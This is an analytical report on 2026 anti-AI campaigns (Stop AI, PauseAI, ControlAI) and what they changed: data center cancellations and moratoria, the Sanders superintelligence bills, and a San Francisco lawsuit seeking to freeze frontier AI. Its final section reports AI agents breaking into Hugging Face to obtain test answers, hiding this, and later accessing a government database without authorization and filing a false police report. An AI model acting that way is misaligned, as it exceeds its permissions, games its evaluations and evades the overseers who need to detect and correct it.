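The clearest change at Stop AI after Kirchner's disappearance was in its message. Hall said the group would try to offer more hope and scare people less, and one of his ideas was a global general strike. He thought the disagreement over tone, which had started before the assault, had left Kirchner feeling betrayed. Softer messages may frighten fewer newcomers, but they can also convince the most frightened members that their friends have stopped taking the danger seriously, so a group that changes its tone should probably talk to those members first.

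Stop AI handled the emergency mostly responsibly. It expelled Kirchner, kept him from the money, and warned the police and his possible targets, though the warning embarrassed the group. Its public statement was less careful. It ended by telling Kirchner that he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from", and then, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under a copy of WIRED's report called the slogan really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of an attack, and said that Kirchner should never work on AI issues again.

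### How the authorities responded

The authorities took a much harder line after the firebombing. A state judge ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), federal prosecutor Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The document may help prosecutors argue that this was the purpose, but Moreno-Gama's mental state could make that harder to prove.

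Official concern has also spread beyond the two men. In July, קאהאן reported on the Israeli news site ynet that American security agencies were worried about groups opposed to AI (*מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, 2026). Kirchner's disappearance had raised fears of a violent struggle against technology companies and their computing infrastructure.

Security agencies have good reason to look for people planning attacks, but they could lose useful sources if they treat peaceful organizers as suspects. In November 2025, Stop AI's members called the police about a friend before OpenAI locked its doors. They might hesitate to call again if they thought it would put the whole group under investigation.

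## What the campaigns have changed in legislatures, courts and companies

By December 2026 no government had banned superintelligence or paused the training of frontier AI, the goals Stop AI, PauseAI and ControlAI were formed to pursue. Opponents of AI could point to smaller results, such as canceled data centers, bills in Congress and Parliament, and a lawsuit against five developers, but it is harder to tell which of these they caused. In this section, a result is a well-supported effect of a campaign if records or the decision-makers connect it to the campaign. It is a plausible effect if campaigners worked for it and the timing fits but something else could explain it, and an unsupported one if nothing connects it to the campaign.

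### Canceled and delayed data centers

Local opponents have achieved the most visible results. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counted 45 data centers worth $68 billion that opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported about twice that value, the highest quarterly total the project has recorded. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) puts Data Center Watch's figure for all of 2025 at $156 billion. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) summarizes a separate count that Relae published in November, which covers only cancellations.

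| Period | What counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Canceled | 16, up from 7 a year earlier | $64 billion |

The first two rows combine projects delayed by a few months with projects that will never be built. An earlier study, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two and found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the blocked share was also 28% in the second quarter of 2026, opponents blocked about $19 billion of projects and delayed the rest. Adding quarters together may also count a project twice, first as delayed and later as blocked.

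The number of affected projects was more than half the number of large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Many of the affected projects may date from earlier quarters, however, so this doesn't mean that opponents stop half of all data centers. Data Center Watch also sells detailed reports, which developers have more reason to buy if they think opposition is a serious risk. In August 2026, an overview by the law firm McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), still gave the value of blocked and delayed projects as $64 billion, the total from that first study.

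Opposition is only one reason data centers open late. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 would not open on time, and listed power constraints and equipment shortages as causes alongside local resistance (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). A contractor told Construction Dive (2026) that electrical equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive. A developer who can't get a transformer may blame local opposition for the delay, or abandon the project when residents object.

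The cancellations are better evidence. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count after residents asked them to, denying seven and blocking four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. They are good evidence that local campaigns had an effect, but they don't support crediting Stop AI, PauseAI or ControlAI. Most opponents have local complaints, and ControlAI doesn't favor a moratorium on data centers. President Trump has suggested that the opposition is a "China PR thing", but experts told PolitiFact that this was exaggerated.

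The industry has kept growing despite this opposition. Data center construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant, according to the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Construction Dive's count of planned projects roughly tripled between March and August. Its count of operating data centers more than doubled over the same period, faster than anyone could build them, so part of both increases probably comes from adding sites it had previously missed. Still, companies are clearly starting far more projects than opponents are stopping. Local approval now constrains where they build, but there is little sign so far that it has delayed the training of any model.

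### Moratoria

More than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers by August, by McGuireWoods' count. Some acted before anyone had proposed a data center there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a moratorium through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, because of the limited local water supply. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached neighboring towns.

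Statewide bans have done worse. Legislators introduced moratorium bills in 15 states during the 2025–26 session, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a data center planned on the site of a closed mill, as Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* explains. South Dakota lawmakers left the decision to local governments and barred the state from taking it away. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, a bill failed even though its sponsor belonged to the majority party (MultiState, 2026).

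New York went furthest. On June 4 its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). On July 14, before deciding on that bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing large data centers for one year (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* called it the first statewide pause in the country. The order covers projects of 50 megawatts or more (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026), while the bill would have started at 20 megawatts.

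Hochul cited utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for New Yorkers as her reasons for the moratorium. Brown (2026) reports in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* that her order also starts a proceeding to make data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own.

The wider opposition plausibly led to the order, since Hochul adopted its arguments and a legislature had just voted for something stronger. But she faced voters in November and had reason to worry about electricity bills even without organized protests. Texas also halted new grid connections for data centers until it had audited them, and its Republican governor's main concern appears to have been the grid. Nothing connects either decision to warnings about extinction.

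### The two Sanders bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has sponsored two bills that come much closer to what the extinction campaigns want. The first, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The draft is dated March 24, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York backed the House version. The bill uses a moratorium, the local campaigns' favorite tool, to pursue the safety campaigns' goal. A company couldn't end the moratorium by paying for its own power.

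The second, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes after the technology itself. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, announced it on September 3, and he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it later that month. It would do four main things:

- permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence
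- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models
- make that regulator a cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk
- direct the government to seek international agreements so that nobody builds superintelligence anywhere

Violators of a proposed US ban on developing superintelligent AI could get up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), though an AI wrote that summary.

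*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's outline of their bill, defines superintelligence broadly. The definition includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most researchers use "AGI" to mean roughly a system that matches people across many tasks, so the bill is closer to Stop AI's demand than its title suggests. It may also cover models already on sale, depending on whether "human" means an average person or an expert, which a prosecutor would need to know.

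The pause, however, is weaker than the one PauseAI wants. It ends when a regulator has rules and a review process, which might take a year or two, whereas PauseAI wants developers to guarantee safety before a pause ends.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. It needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the signature of a president whose policy is to win the AI race. It also expires when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. When they announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support unclear but suggested that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. Axios also pointed out that Sanders and Steve Bannon already agree about data centers. An alliance like that could matter more in the next Congress than the bill's current number of cosponsors.

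The campaigns could plausibly have influenced Sen. Bernie Sanders's two bills, but this has not been established. His office's announcement of the first, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause and recent remarks by Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in favor of slowing down if others did. The letter inspired PauseAI, but none of the three groups wrote it. ControlAI has briefed many congressional offices, but there is no public record that a briefing led to either bill.

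The evidence that ControlAI has influenced legislation is much stronger in Britain. ControlAI had input into Alex Sobel's March amendment on emergency shutdowns. Its influence on his September bill is at least plausible, because the bill would enact ControlAI's central demand, a ban on superintelligence.

### State AI laws, the federal override and the midterms

State laws on frontier AI have so far required much less than a halt to development. California's SB 53 (September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. PauseAI US campaigns for state safeguards, but other safety nonprofits did more of the detailed work on these laws, and Anthropic supported SB 53. The wider safety movement plausibly influenced the laws, but there is no evidence that street protest did.

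The industry's allies have tried to override such laws from Washington. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Safety campaigners opposed the moratorium, but so did 40 state attorneys general, many governors, child safety groups and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. A coalition that large would probably have won without PauseAI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the laws stand unless a judge strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

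In the November 2026 midterms, AI most often reached voters through data centers. Seventeen ballot measures had advanced by late September, covering issues such as zoning, noise, water and whether residents should vote on each project. McLaren describes the election as "ruled by" these measures. The measures are well supported as an effect of local organizing, because someone has to write each one and get it onto a ballot.

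It is unclear whether the issue changed who won. Before the vote, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. Afterward, the Daily Yonder, a rural news outlet, found a mixed effect in rural counties. Politicians may still believe the issue affects elections. Later in November, the Alabama Reflector reported that some leading House Democrats were urging a national moratorium on new data centers, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor.

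### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable's education fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. None of the three protest groups is a plaintiff. The nonprofits asked the court to do something Congress had not done, and their demand is close to the one Irreplaceable's marchers had made three weeks earlier.

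The plaintiffs want an injunction freezing development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) says the suit targets systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful.

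California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff sue a business for breaking another law, even if that law gives private citizens no right to sue. "Unfair" is vaguer, and lets a court weigh a practice's harm against its benefits. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the law, but they can get their money back or a court order to stop the practice, which is useful to people who want a halt.

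Most of the opening evidence comes from the defendants. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, so these will be hard to exclude, although calling a product dangerous doesn't amount to admitting that it is illegal.

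The plaintiffs face at least four obstacles:

1. **Finding a broken law.** No California statute forbids building AGI. Where a company's agents broke into someone's computers, the plaintiffs can point to laws against hacking, but an order based on those laws might only require better containment.
2. **Standing.** Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court made this easier for nonprofits in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which lets an organization count staff time it diverted to fight a practice, as long as it wasn't just preparing to sue. These groups have a fair chance here.
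3. **Judges' reluctance.** California courts can decline such cases when deciding them would mean setting complex economic policy, which they prefer to leave to legislators and regulators. A freeze on frontier AI is about as complex as economic policy gets.
4. **Reach.** An order would bind only the companies in the case. Their American rivals and every Chinese developer could carry on.

Lawyers were doubtful before anyone filed a lawsuit, as in Law360's September article *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast*. The plaintiffs' best realistic result may be a ruling that lets the case proceed far enough for them to demand internal documents about the risks. An order limited to specific break-ins is also possible, but a general freeze seems very unlikely.

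Bot Mutiny reported that, as of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer after they receive a complaint, so answers weren't due before mid-December. Campaigners brought this case, but it has not yet changed anything at the companies, and there is no evidence that it has affected AI development.

The suit could also weaken Stop AI's necessity defense, because prosecutors can now point to people who asked a court for a freeze instead of blocking a door.

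In September, AI users in Florida and California sued some of the same companies for the opposite reason. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down together (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The users say a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). If they win, a voluntary pause of the kind Stop the AI Race wants would become legally risky, but a pause required by law would be safe.

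### What companies have credited to protest

No AI developer appears to have credited a protest with a change in how it trains or releases models. Amodei never responded to Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike. OpenAI attributed its two pauses to security failures.

The strongest evidence that the campaigns have had influence is the change in what executives say, but it is thin. Anthropic made its conditional promise in June, three months after marchers had asked for one. But Hassabis and Amodei had both spoken in favor of a conditional slowdown by February, before the march. Trazzi's hunger strike came before those statements, so protest could have played a part in them. It is about as likely that Trazzi built his marches around things the executives already believed.

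The employees' petition in July is similar. Managers probably gave it more thought than they gave a march past the office. Some of the signatories may have talked to protesters before signing, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they did.

Companies do give local opponents credit. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback. Three months later it promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its data centers' costs. There is good evidence that opposition caused the Caledonia decision. But Microsoft gave up only one site and said it would look for another nearby, which is much easier for a company than giving up a model.

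### Activists or runaway agents

The strongest rival explanation for the politics of late 2026 is that AI frightened politicians without the campaigns' help. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test assignment. Axios reported that there were more than a thousand agents, and that they tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it was against instructions. The plaintiffs in San Francisco say OpenAI took days to notice. They also list later incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

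Common Dreams describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Sanders mentioned the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill. So there is good evidence that the incidents influenced the bill's timing. But if they were the only cause, little should have happened before July.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Main reason given |
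|---|---|---|
| March 18 | Sobel's emergency shutdown amendment | Disasters involving AI or data centers |
| March 24 | Draft of Sanders's data center moratorium | Warnings by experts and industry leaders |
| June 4 | New York legislature's moratorium | Effects of large data centers |
| July 14 | Hochul's order | Utility bills and resources |
| September 3 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control, including the July attack |
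| November 12 | Lawsuit in San Francisco | The July attack and executives' warnings |

The first three came before the attack, and Hochul's order was unrelated to it. Sanders was already warning of catastrophe in March, so the incidents can't explain why he cared about the subject. But they may well explain why he went from trying to stop construction to proposing prison sentences for building superintelligence.

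A politician alarmed by agents that escape a test could instead have asked for better test environments, mandatory incident reports or liability for break-ins, all of which follow more directly from what went wrong. A ban on superintelligence follows only if one sees the escape as an early, weak version of something much worse. ControlAI and PauseAI had spent years telling politicians that, and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement had already called for the same ban. Politicians plausibly got the idea of a ban from campaigners and came to see it as urgent because of the incidents.

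ControlAI's list of British supporters barely grew between May and August, despite the July attack, which is slight evidence against the incidents as an explanation. But ControlAI may not have updated the total promptly, and Parliament was on its summer break for much of that time. Sobel's bill came after members returned.

Better evidence would have to come from the politicians' offices, through emails, diaries or staff willing to say whose draft they started from. Without it, the effect of extinction campaigns on Congress is plausible but unproven. An incident that made headlines around the world was probably the bigger cause.
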